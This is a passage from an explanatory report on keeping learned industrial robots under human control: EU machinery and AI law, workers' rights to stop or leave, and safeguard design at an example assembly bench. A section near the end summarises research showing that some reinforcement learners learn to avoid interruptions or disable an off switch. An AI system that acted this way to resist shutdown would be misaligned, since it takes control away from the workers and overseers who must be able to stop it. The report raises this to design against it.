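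Calvert wants to make these conditions usable by engineers. His framework divides a system into components and links each one to the people who influence it, whether closely, like an operator, or from a distance, like a designer or regulator. He criticises an existing framework for weapons because it covers only the operator. In earlier work on automated driving, Calvert and colleagues scored how much meaningful control each person involved could exert. A similar score for the worker at the gearbox bench would probably be much lower than their place beside the red button suggests.

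Critics have complained for years that the concept is too abstract to apply, and Calvert accepts that it still gives too little explicit guidance. His review covers weapons, driving and healthcare because work on the idea is more advanced there than in fields such as manufacturing. But the basic requirements he reports from the weapons debate fit a factory quite well. They include predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and the chance to intervene in time, which roughly match foreseeability, comprehensibility and cancellation. They also include accountability, which a worker can't provide alone.

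Calvert also describes three ways of keeping a weapon under control, each of which has a counterpart at the gearbox bench. People can watch the system constantly and intervene when necessary, but this depends on sustained attention, which fades. They can reserve every critical decision for a person, but a worker who had to approve 300 trips a shift might soon approve them without looking. Or they can set limits on the system in advance, such as a maximum speed, force and working area. These limits hold even when the worker is looking at a bolt, and the person who sets them has time to think and can take responsibility for the decision.

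## What does the law require?

Lawmakers can put duties on the company that builds a robot, on the employer who puts people beside it, or on both. The most detailed rules about a robot's own decisions are European and bind manufacturers. Workers' rights to stop or walk away come from workplace laws, which bind employers and mostly predate robots that make their own decisions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines that reach the EU market from that date, so a factory can keep using an arm it bought in 2026 under the old rules. But a later change can bring the arm under the new rules. Anyone who alters a machine or its software in a way the manufacturer did not plan must assess the machine's safety again if the change adds enough risk to need significant new protection.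 A factory that replaced the gearbox arm's written rules with a learned controller could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties.

### Telling people what the robot will do, and why

Annex III of the Regulation lists the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, covers both foreseeing and understanding what a machine will do. Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why".

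The duty applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. This includes a controller that keeps learning at the bench but not an arm that follows a fixed program or written rules, although such an arm can also surprise people. It is less clear whether the duty covers a controller that finished its training before delivery, since its behaviour no longer evolves even though nobody can look up its choices.

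Operators are also the only people the robot must give this information to. The Regulation defines them broadly, as people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so the man inspecting the palletizer at Ottogi SF would probably have counted as one. A colleague who walks past the gearbox bench is probably not an operator. The Regulation calls anyone in a danger zone an "exposed person", but this clause does not mention exposed persons.

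Annex III also gives manufacturers some leeway. Its requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art doesn't allow a machine to meet all their objectives, the machine must come as close as possible. The maker of a learned controller could argue that nobody can yet reliably extract the controller's true reasons, and Karnik and colleagues' test of a simulated arm's stated reasoning would support that argument. The state of the art would be a weaker excuse for failing to show where a robot arm is about to go, because a controller that has planned a path can display it.

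The clause requires explanations to be comprehensible but does not mention accuracy. A clear but false explanation might therefore satisfy its wording, though probably not its purpose. Under another section of Annex III, the information needed to control a machine must be unambiguous and not so extensive that it overloads the operator.

Under Section 1.1.6, designers should also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration and machines that set the pace of work. A manufacturer's safety plan that assumed the gearbox worker would watch the arm all shift would be hard to reconcile with this section. However, these are principles for reducing strain "to the minimum possible", and Annex III sets no limit on how many minutes a worker may spend monitoring.

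### Limits, corrections and records

Section 1.2.1 of the European Union's regulation adds three requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines.

The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. At the gearbox bench, the arm would not be allowed to reach over the worker's side if the manufacturer had excluded that side. Within the permitted space, the arm could still take a different curve on every trip, so the rule limits where it can surprise the worker but doesn't make its next move easier to foresee.

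It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The section does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly, so it may not give workers a right to override the machine. A software update from the manufacturer might satisfy the requirement, but it would not help a worker when a housing is moving towards them.

Third, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. If a learned camera system at the gearbox bench failed to detect a hand, the data should help show why. But this requirement covers only systems that perform safety functions, so it would not apply to the learned controller's decision to pass over housing six and swing wide for housing seven.

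Under the Regulation, these records serve "exclusively" to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to Annex III. The Regulation gives the injured worker, the safety representative and the union no right to see them. A court might obtain them under national law, but if a claim began 18 months after the accident, the manufacturer or employer could already have deleted them. A separate log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover five years and has the same limited use.

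Other parts of the section apply to all machines. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor an operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The gearbox arm's controller would not be allowed to shorten the scanner's stopping distance, even if it had learned that shorter distances raised output. The robot that Yusuf and colleagues propose would choose its safety zone partly based on a worker's mood, and every zone it could choose would have to be safe enough.

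### The stop, and the start after it

For cancellation, the law relies mostly on older ideas. Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Like ISO's emergency-stop standard, Annex III requires the stop to work in every operating mode and to back up other safeguards, not replace them. A manufacturer would therefore break this rule by relying on the emergency stop instead of installing the scanner.

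Each workstation also needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards there, and a stop must take priority over a start. Annex III does not require a control that lets the worker replace one decision with another. The gearbox worker can stop the arm on its way to a cracked housing, but may have no way to make it take the other one.

The rules on starting would have mattered more at Ottogi SF. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and people in the zone must have time to leave or prevent the start. In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself if this creates no hazard.

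Manufacturers must also expect people to misuse machines in predictable ways. Guards and protective devices must be hard to bypass and must block the view of the work as little as possible. A blocked view is one of the reasons workers give for defeating them.

### Supervising robots that drive themselves

A later chapter of Annex III covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as a vehicle that carries housings between halls. It introduces a supervisor, who watches from a distance and not all the time. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that lets the supervisor stop it, start it, or bring it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do this only while they can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to run.

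The information supervisors receive must give them a "complete and accurate view" of the machine and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations, including impending ones. The clause on explaining planned actions does not include the phrase "complete and accurate view".

Even so, the chapter requires safeguards that do not depend on the supervisor. The vehicle's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives it an order. The vehicle must also operate in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. This is more realistic than expecting one person to notice every dangerous turn on a screen.

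This chapter protects someone standing in the vehicle's path less than it protects the person at the screen. Annex III's general rules on stop controls, including the emergency stop, do not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, which has separate rules on braking. The duty to give a warning before starting applies to mobile machines only when they reverse.

### Who checks the manufacturer

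For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own product. The Regulation demands an outside check for a few categories, and the gearbox arm shows how narrowly they apply:

| Part of the installation | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Learned controller that chooses the housing, path and speed | The manufacturer, unless the controller also performs a safety function |
| Learned camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person | An independent body, if the system counts as self-evolving |
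| Conventional scanner | The manufacturer, if it follows the official European standards in full |

This makes sense if the safety control can contain any mistake the learned controller makes. It works less well for mistakes the safety control cannot detect, such as gripping an oily housing too weakly above someone's foot.

industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, complains that lawmakers cut the categories needing an independent check from 25 to six while they negotiated the Regulation. Industry wanted to delay some of the checks that remain. Several associations asked for at least 24 more months, counted from the day the European Commission, the EU's executive, settles its guidance on the learned safety systems. Their *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* argued that disagreement over which products need the check can affect how engineers design a machine's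 software from the start. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, opposed the delay, and the amendment that the EU passed in July 2026 did not include it.

Even the word "self-evolving" is open to argument. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the Commission planned to publish its guide in the last quarter of 2026 and had released draft chapters dated 18 October. That schedule leaves manufacturers little time before January.

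### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a whole article on human oversight, Article 14. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
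- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 therefore goes further than the Machinery Regulation on comprehensibility and cancellation. It requires an override as well as a stop, and it identifies over-reliance as a problem. It does less for foreseeability, because a person can understand a system's limits and still not know where the robot's arm will move next.

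The article applies only to high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. The learned camera system at the gearbox bench might well qualify. The learned controller that picks housings probably would not, although its choices are the ones that puzzle the worker.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from one list in the AI Act to another when it took effect on 27 July 2026. As a result, Article 14 and most of the other high-risk duties will not apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add requirements reflecting those duties to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It will add them through a delegated act, a law that the Commission writes itself and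 that the European Parliament or the national governments can block.

The Commission's instructions cover the Act's requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, and some duties of its developer, such as keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. They leave out Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. Under that article, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Even if Annex III copied Article 14 exactly, so that a machine could be overseen, AI law might not require the employer to appoint anyone able to oversee it. That duty would have to come from general workplace law.

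### The argument over the move

Industry mainly objected to duplication. Without the change, a manufacturer with a learned safety system would have had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade association, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The machine builders' association VDMA spoke of "burdensome double regulation", according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*.

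The €600,000 is an upper figure that DIGITALEUROPE derived from a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, so it is hardly neutral evidence. The AI Act already let manufacturers include its checks in their existing procedures. Before the deal, industriAll Europe asked for evidence that machine makers faced a disproportionate burden. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators received the machinery amendment at short notice and argued over it for a long time.

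The unions fear that protections will be lost in the transfer. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, ETUC describes a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians. The AI fails to recognise a colleague and the driver brakes just in time, but there is no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find the cause. ETUC wants every safeguard in the AI Act copied across in full, well before the deadline, with unions and safety experts involved.

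This complaint is partly overstated. ETUC contrasts the new arrangement with clear rules that applied directly, but the AI Act's high-risk duties for products had not yet begun to apply. They were due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for products other than machinery. If the Commission keeps to its deadline, machinery will come under equivalent rules no later than lifts or medical devices. The driver in ETUC's forklift example would also have some protection from January 2027 if the forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, because the Machinery Regulation requires a record of safety decisions, though the driver could not demand to see it.

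The danger is that the Commission adopts the delegated act late or puts too little in it. If it missed its deadline, the AI Act would not start applying to machinery again. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) takes the middle view that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. ETUC says the Commission has launched a proposal, but the Commission appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026.

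Until then, manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, but most of these are unfinished. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. ETUC adds that a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

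The two sides also disagree about what a "safety component" is. In the amended AI Act, the term covers a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The introduction to the amendment excludes systems that solely assist the user, improve performance or add convenience. Emergency braking for pedestrians should qualify on either ground. But the developer states the part's purpose, so one that marketed the brake as "driver assistance" could try to argue that the exclusion applies.

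### The right to stop work and leave

Workers' rights in the EU rest mainly on Directive 89/391/EEC, the general law on safety at work since 1989, which each country has turned into national law. Under Article 8, employers must let workers stop work and go somewhere safe when danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable, and must not penalise those who leave. Employers also may not normally ask workers to return while a serious and imminent danger remains.

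The same article comes close to giving workers a legal right to press the emergency stop. When workers cannot reach a superior, they must be able to take appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger, using the knowledge and equipment they have. The employer may not hold a mistake against them unless they acted carelessly or negligently. A gearbox worker who stops the arm because it seems to be heading for a colleague's hand should therefore not be punished, even if the arm would have turned away. The protection is weaker for a worker who stops the arm ten times a shift because its paths look odd, since an employer can dispute that the danger was serious or imminent.

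For that worker, the right to be consulted may be more useful. Employers have to consult workers or their representatives on safety matters, including when they choose equipment or introduce new technology. Workers' safety representatives can ask for measures to remove a danger, and can appeal to the authorities if they think the employer's protection is inadequate. A crew could use these rights to demand a slower robot arm or a display of its next move, but the employer makes the final decision.

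Under the directive, workers also must not disconnect or alter safety devices arbitrarily, but their duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility. A manager who tolerates a bypassed scanner therefore cannot shift that responsibility to the person who bypassed it.

Unions want the law to go further. In a statement on industriAll Europe's website, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) calls for the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to include a right for workers "to challenge and overturn automated decisions". That right would help with decisions workers have time to dispute, such as the pace a robot sets or the order of jobs, but it would add little once a robot's arm is moving.

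### The United States

American law has no counterpart to the European clause on explaining planned actions. OSHA has traditionally had no specific standard for robots. It relies on general rules for guarding machines and locking off their power, and on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

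Everyone in the industry knows that a moving arm can crush someone against a post. But if a learned controller injured a worker through a kind of movement nobody had seen before, OSHA might find it harder to show that the hazard was "recognised". Inspectors can cite R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218, as evidence of what the industry knows. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

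OSHA's lockout rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer provides other effective protection. Clearing a jam can qualify. Many of the workers in Layne's study died during short jobs of roughly this kind, so it matters a great deal whether the other protection works.

American workers can refuse dangerous work under narrower conditions than European workers can. They must reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative, and lack the time to get the danger removed through the usual channels. Where possible, they must also have asked the employer to correct it. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a mesh screen above a factory's conveyors, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it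 and died. That kind of danger lasts long enough for a person to refuse. A robot arm that has nearly hit a worker twice in a week might also justify a refusal, but the worker would have to explain why a third near miss was likely, and may know very little about what determines the arm's path.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's safety regulations have more specific rules for robots. Employers must fence off industrial robots or protect people by other means, unless the robots meet recognised safety standards. When someone works within a robot's reach to repair, inspect or clean it, the employer must normally stop the robot and keep anyone else from starting it, for example by locking the start switch and keeping the key separately, or by hanging up a sign.

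The rule describes almost exactly the precautions that were missing at Ottogi SF, so the death there is poor evidence of a gap in the law. But the rule is weak where it relies on a sign, which, unlike a lock, works only if the next person reads it.

Korean workers may stop work and leave when an accident is imminent, and employers may not punish workers who had reasonable grounds for leaving. South Korea goes further than most countries in holding senior managers responsible. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 2022, a manager whose neglect of safety duties leads to a death faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. This gives managers a reason to care about the lock but does not help workers understand the robot. The country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, health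 care and transport. Ordinary factory robots are not on its list, though the government can add to it.

China's Work Safety Law likewise lets workers stop work or leave in an emergency that directly threatens their safety, and forbids employers to cut their pay or dismiss them for it. The standards China is drafting for humanoids may eventually matter more to people who work beside robots.

### How much warning is enough?

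None of these laws sets a numerical standard for foreseeability. The Machinery Regulation requires a start-up warning to give people time to get out, and the time they need depends on where they are. Someone standing 2 metres inside a robot cell who takes 0.7 seconds to react and walks at 1.6 metres per second needs about two seconds. If the same person is crouching under the arm and takes three seconds to get up, they need about five seconds. A manufacturer who tested the warning only with people standing by the door could make it far too short.

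The clause on planned actions does not mention time. Suppose the gearbox arm projects an arrow onto the bench half a second before each movement. The arrow is comprehensible and shows what the arm will do, but a worker who needs 0.7 seconds to react cannot use it to stop the arm before it moves.

The laws also don't specify how often a display may be wrong, how to test whether an explanation is true, or how many needless stops a careful worker may cause before a manager can object. Standards and the Commission's guide could set some of these limits and tests. Until they do, each manufacturer and employer has to choose its own, and an inspector or a court may not examine those choices until someone has been hurt.

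## How should oversight be designed into a shared workplace?

An employer who sets up the gearbox bench has to make these choices before the first shift. It helps to list the hazards first, remove as many as possible, assign the rest to automatic safeguards, and only then decide what to ask of the worker. An employer who starts with the worker is likely to end up relying on an emergency stop button and an instruction to pay attention.

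### Listing the hazards

Hazards depend on what people are doing, so the list should go task by task and include the short jobs outside normal production that came up often in Layne's study.

*Cobot Workplace Safety Checklists* (2022), from the Centre for Work Health and Safety, a government research centre in New South Wales, Australia, is a useful starting point. The checklists contain yes-or-no questions about the robot, its gripper, other equipment, the task, the workplace, the operator and ethics. Every "no" leads to a risk assessment. The questions include whether the arm moves as little as the task reasonably allows, whether operators know what to do when the robot misbehaves, and whether safety procedures are easy enough that nobody will want to bypass them. The checklists rely on the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, so an employer now has to check the technical points against the 2025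 edition.

Some of the checklist's questions concern comfort more than control. The checklist notes that operators like to personalise robots, for instance with a wig, and that this can increase their trust. As with the robot arm that Roesler named Paul, a better impression of a robot is little evidence of whether it is safe.

The people who do the work should help write the list. *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems* (Guertler, Amin and colleagues, 2022), which draws on a review of published research and industry interviews, recommends involving staff in the design of the workplace and planning for "temporary workplace visitors". At the gearbox bench, that means asking the fitters, the cleaner, the night-shift technician and the contractor who services the scanner. A manager may not know, for example, that people lean across the bench to pick up dropped screws.

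The list for the bench might begin like this:

| Task | What could go wrong | Change to the design | Automatic safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming the arm | It moves towards the technician's face | Prepare most movements in simulation | Speed limit of 130 mm per second, enabling switch |
| Fitting housings | The arm hits a reaching hand | Keep the arm's drop-off point out of reach | Speed and separation monitoring |
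| Fitting housings | A housing slips above someone's foot | Put a shelf under the arm's path | None |
| Clearing a jam | The arm starts while a hand is under it | Make jams reachable from outside | Scanner blocks the start |
| Cleaning the scanner | The arm restarts once the scanner's view is clear | Mount the scanner so people can clean it from outside | Manual reset |
| Restarting | A colleague is still behind the rack | Push the rack against the wall | Scanner covers the remaining floor |

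The 130 mm per second limit comes from the earlier calculation for a slow reaction at a distance of 20 cm. No automatic safeguard at the bench would help with the slipping housing, so the shelf matters more than any software improvement.

### Keeping the arm out of reach

The most effective change to the bench is to arrange it so that the worker and the arm don't need the same space. Suppose the arm puts each housing at the top of a gently sloping 80 cm slide, and the worker takes it from the bottom. A sensor that allows for a hand reaching at 2 metres per second needs a separation of 77 cm when the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, and 117 cm when it moves at full speed. If the arm comes straight towards the worker, it can run at full speed until the last 37 cm of its trip, then slow to 0.25 metres per second.

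The 81 cm trip then takes about 1.9 seconds instead of 0.8. Over 300 round trips, the line loses about 11 minutes a shift. That is less than the 20 minutes lost to scanner stops in the earlier example, and the worker has less reason to bypass the scanner.

The slide also makes some of the arm's decisions harmless. A learned controller can choose any curve among the racks, where nobody stands. An engineer can program a fixed, straight approach for the last 37 cm, so the worker sees the same movement every time. The slide also adds hazards, such as a finger caught under a 4 kg housing, and these go on the list too.

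### A separate safety controller

A learned controller can't be trusted to keep within limits just because it did so in testing. The usual remedy is a separate, much simpler safety controller between the learned software and the motors. Many times a second, it checks whether:

- the arm can still stop before the edge of its permitted space;
- the arm's speed is within the limit for its current position;
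- the nearest person is farther away than the required separation distance.

If any answer is no, the safety controller halts the arm, whatever the learned software outputs. Using the earlier figures for the bench, the arm travels 25 cm during an automatic stop from full speed and 5 cm from 0.25 metres per second, so at full speed the controller has to act while the arm is still 25 cm from the edge.

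A safety controller can guarantee that the arm stays inside its space, provided the arm starts with enough room to stop. At each check, the safety controller either confirms that the arm will still have enough room to stop at the next check or starts the stop at once. The arm stays inside in both cases. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses, so it holds even if the choices are random.

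Keeping a safe separation depends on the sensors, the brakes and the load. If a gripper carries two housings by mistake, the arm may need more than 25 cm to stop. If the scanner can't detect a worker crouching behind the rack, the safety controller can't account for that worker when it calculates the separation.

These checks still can't detect a wrong part or a weak grip, and they can't prevent a permitted movement so odd that the worker jumps back into a colleague.

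A learned camera system could detect some people whom the scanner misses. The safest way to add one is to let either device stop the arm and neither cancel the other's stop. If the camera missed one person in 50, the scanner missed one in 1,000, and their failures were unrelated, both devices would miss the same person in only one case in 50,000. But if a rack blocks both views, the camera does not help the person behind it. The camera would also add its own needless stops to the scanner's.

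### What industry is building

Hsu (2026) argues in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing robot safety frameworks assume deterministic machines in controlled surroundings. In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer for the robot, sensor connections, safety software and a laboratory that prepares companies for certification. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* that Agility Robotics is the first company to use it.

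NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes two arrangements. In Agility's humanoid, onboard sensors and computing help manage the space around the robot. An autonomous forklift that loads trailers uses fixed cameras outside the vehicle. According to eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*, such cameras let a robot slow down for something around a blind corner. A fixed camera above the gearbox bench might detect the worker behind the rack.

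This approach relies on AI for safety more than the simple controller does, which makes the system harder to verify. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland was still examining whether the main components were ready for certification. The core software was already certified under ISO 26262, but that standard is for road vehicles, so the certification doesn't show how well a system detects someone crouching in a factory.

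Stopping a robot is also not always the right response to a bad decision, as the falling humanoid showed. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that automation teams define approved exit states in advance for a robot that loses its authorisation to act. At the gearbox bench, an empty arm could stop where it is, but an arm carrying a housing over the shelf could lower it onto the shelf before stopping, provided nobody is near.

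### Working out the rules by computer

With several hazards and several possible responses, the rules for stopping and restarting become hard to check by hand. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, developed a method that generates the rules from a model of the workplace. They applied it to a cell at a British company where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder share the work. The cell already had two sensors that triggered an emergency stop. The new rules were more varied:

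| Hazard | Response | When work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot use the workbench together | The robot stands still with its power on | The person has left the bench |
| Person enters the workbench while the robot is away | The robot limits its force if it brings a part | The person has left the bench |
| Person enters the safeguarded area while the robot or welder is active | The welder switches off and the robot keeps its distance | The person has left and acknowledged a notification |
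| Person is close to the running welder | The welder switches off and the robot stands still | The person has left and someone has reset the cell |

The method represents the cell as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the cell can be in, the actions possible in each, and the probability of each result. Every hazard can be inactive, active or under control, and a faulty sensor can also leave it active but undetected. Engineers score each response by how much it disrupts production, how much it annoys the operator and how much machine effort it requires. One program turns this description into a model, and another searches the model for the best set of rules and checks properties such as whether work can resume after a hazard.

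The largest version covered seven dangerous events and had 21,670 states. An ordinary laptop processor took less than a minute to find rules for it. When Gleirscher and Calinescu selected rules for low nuisance and effort, the model predicted, in six of the seven versions, no accidents after a hazard had been detected. When they selected for productivity, the average chance of reaching safety from a detected hazard without an accident fell to 72% in the largest version, and from the worst state it was zero. This drop is unsurprising because the productivity search gave no weight to avoiding accidents, but it shows why safety should be a fixed requirement in such a search rather than one score among several.

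The perfect results apply only once a sensor has registered the hazard. In the model, the operator walks into the active cell 10% of the time, the range finder fails in 5% of those cases, and an undetected approach to the welder leads to an accident 20% of the time. Together, these probabilities give one accident per 1,000 opportunities, and no rule for responding to a detected hazard can prevent these accidents. Gleirscher and Calinescu had no data from the factory and had to guess the probabilities, so the figure is useful mainly for showing where the remaining risk lies.

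The earlier researchers also did not run the controller in the real cell. In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) went further by turning the rules into working code and testing it with randomised scenarios in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. A factory would still have to measure how often its workers enter the cell and how often its sensors fail.

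### When a worker's override is the hazard

Giving workers more power over the wrong thing can make a workplace less safe. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) simulated a workstation where a laser scanner stopped the robot whenever someone came near. A worker could switch this stop off at the control panel to inspect the process up close.

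Huck and colleagues first built a simple model, without timing, of everything the worker and the robot could do. From this they extracted all 22 sequences of up to ten events that could end with a person in the workspace of a running robot. In one, the worker starts the robot with the override on, walks away to fetch a part, comes back and puts it down in front of the moving arm. The panel allows each of these steps. A detailed simulation then confirmed that all 22 sequences were dangerous.

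The researchers had planted the flaw and consider such a button unlikely on a real robot. But tampering was common in the German survey, so an improvised version may be less unusual. In either case, the person bypasses a safeguard rather than cancelling the robot's decision, which would have made it stop.

Workers sometimes still need to look closely. At the gearbox bench, a camera could show them the gripper from a distance. If that isn't enough, the arm could move very slowly, and only while the worker holds an enabling switch. Letting go would restore normal protection, so nobody would have to remember to switch it back on.

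In Huck and colleagues' other test, which resembles the gearbox bench more closely, a robot inserts a gearwheel into a housing while a worker assembles the cover. The simple model and the simulation identified the same 44 dangerous sequences, but the model also raised 39 false alarms and missed 11 sequences that the simulation found. In some of the missed sequences, a worker who was bent over the part pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. The model had left out such details of posture. People who use the bench every day might well have mentioned the elbow, which is another reason to have them write the list.

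### What to leave to people

Once the safeguards are in place, the employer can decide which decisions still need a person. Approving every trip should not be one of them. For the gearbox bench, the division could be:

| Decision | What a person does | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Path and speed among the racks | Nothing | None needed |
| Which housing comes next | Foresees it, and rejects it if necessary | About 1.9 seconds |
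| Continuing with a slipping or jammed part | Cancels it | Several seconds |
| Restarting after a fault | Approves it from a place with a full view | As long as it takes |
| Using a new version of the software | Approves it after tests with the crew | Days |

If the controller chooses the next housing when the arm releases the last one, a lamp can mark the choice during the arm's return trip, giving a worker time to reject it. A worker who needs 0.7 seconds to press a "reject" button then has 1.2 seconds to judge the housing, which is enough to spot a cracked flange but probably not a fine scratch. If the worker does nothing, the arm takes the housing.

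The disadvantage of choosing early is that the controller can't use anything the camera detects during the return trip. If the chosen housing rolls away, the arm should either stop or mark a new choice and wait, which takes extra time. Otherwise workers will learn from the lamp to expect something that sometimes doesn't happen.

Guertler and colleagues explain that the older specification for collaborative robots requires that an operator be able either to stop the arm at any time with a single action or to leave the shared space unobstructed. Providing both would be sensible at the gearbox bench, because a worker holding a housing may find it easier to step back than to press a button.

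### What frequent stops can teach a robot

If a robot learns from its experience at work, stopping it can change what it learns. Many learning systems use reinforcement, which means the software adjusts its choices to get more of a numerical reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip outside is then only 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

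At the gearbox bench, workers might stop the arm more often on its way to the left rack because they can see that side better. The controller could learn to choose the right rack more often, where workers stop the arm less because they notice less. In principle, a learning system could even learn to take actions that make the stop button harder to use.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own action, and prove that the outcome depends on the learning rule. Two well-known rules update their estimate Q of how valuable it is to take action a in situation s:

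Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × Q(s′, action actually taken)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much later rewards count. When the robot goes outside and a person shuts it down, Q-learning still uses the value of the best available action, carrying the box. Sarsa uses the value of the shutdown, the action that happened, so its estimate for going outside falls. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

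The proof cannot be used for a red emergency-stop button because it requires the system to ignore some presses while it is learning. Otherwise, the system might never learn what the interrupted actions lead to. The share of ignored presses must shrink towards zero. One permitted schedule sets it at 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation, so the robot ignores one press in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. A designer can choose lower shares, but even one in 100 is worse than the failure rate of the emergency stop that staff test only once a year, which is about one in 250 presses.

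The emergency stop has to work every time, independently of the learning system. A company can let the robot learn in simulation or behind a fence, where nobody gets hurt if it ignores a practice stop signal, and freeze the software before the robot reaches the workbench. The next version can still learn to ignore stops if the developer trains it on records from the workbench. Those records should mark each stop as a person's intervention so that the training doesn't treat it as a failed trip.

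Ignoring stops during learning also discards information. If workers keep stopping the arm near the left rack because it comes too close, the arm should change its behaviour there. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the rewards already describe the task correctly, but in this case they would not. An engineer would have to find out why people pressed the button, and then change the arm's permitted space or the reward.

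*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) supports the distinction between learning rules. It extends the Q-learning result to any change in a robot's chosen action. In a small simulated grid, ordinary Sarsa and a method that searches directly for high rewards both learned to disable an off switch, while Q-learning didn't. These proofs assume that the system faces a limited number of situations and visits each one again and again. A large neural network that controls an arm from camera images meets neither condition, so its developer would have to test for such behavior instead of relying on the proofs.

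### Testing the people and the bench together

One item on the New South Wales checklist is whether the operator knows "the intended behaviour of the cobot at any time". A manager can tick "yes" without finding out. The following acceptance tests would instead measure each of the three conditions of control. They are proposals, not taken from any existing standard, and the pass marks are examples.

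| Condition | Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Workers name the arm's next action one second before it starts | 90% correct |
| Comprehensibility | Workers identify why the arm has halted and what would make it move again | 95% correct, and nobody calls a live arm safe to enter |
| Cancellation | Workers stop a staged fault within the available distance | Every worker, every time |

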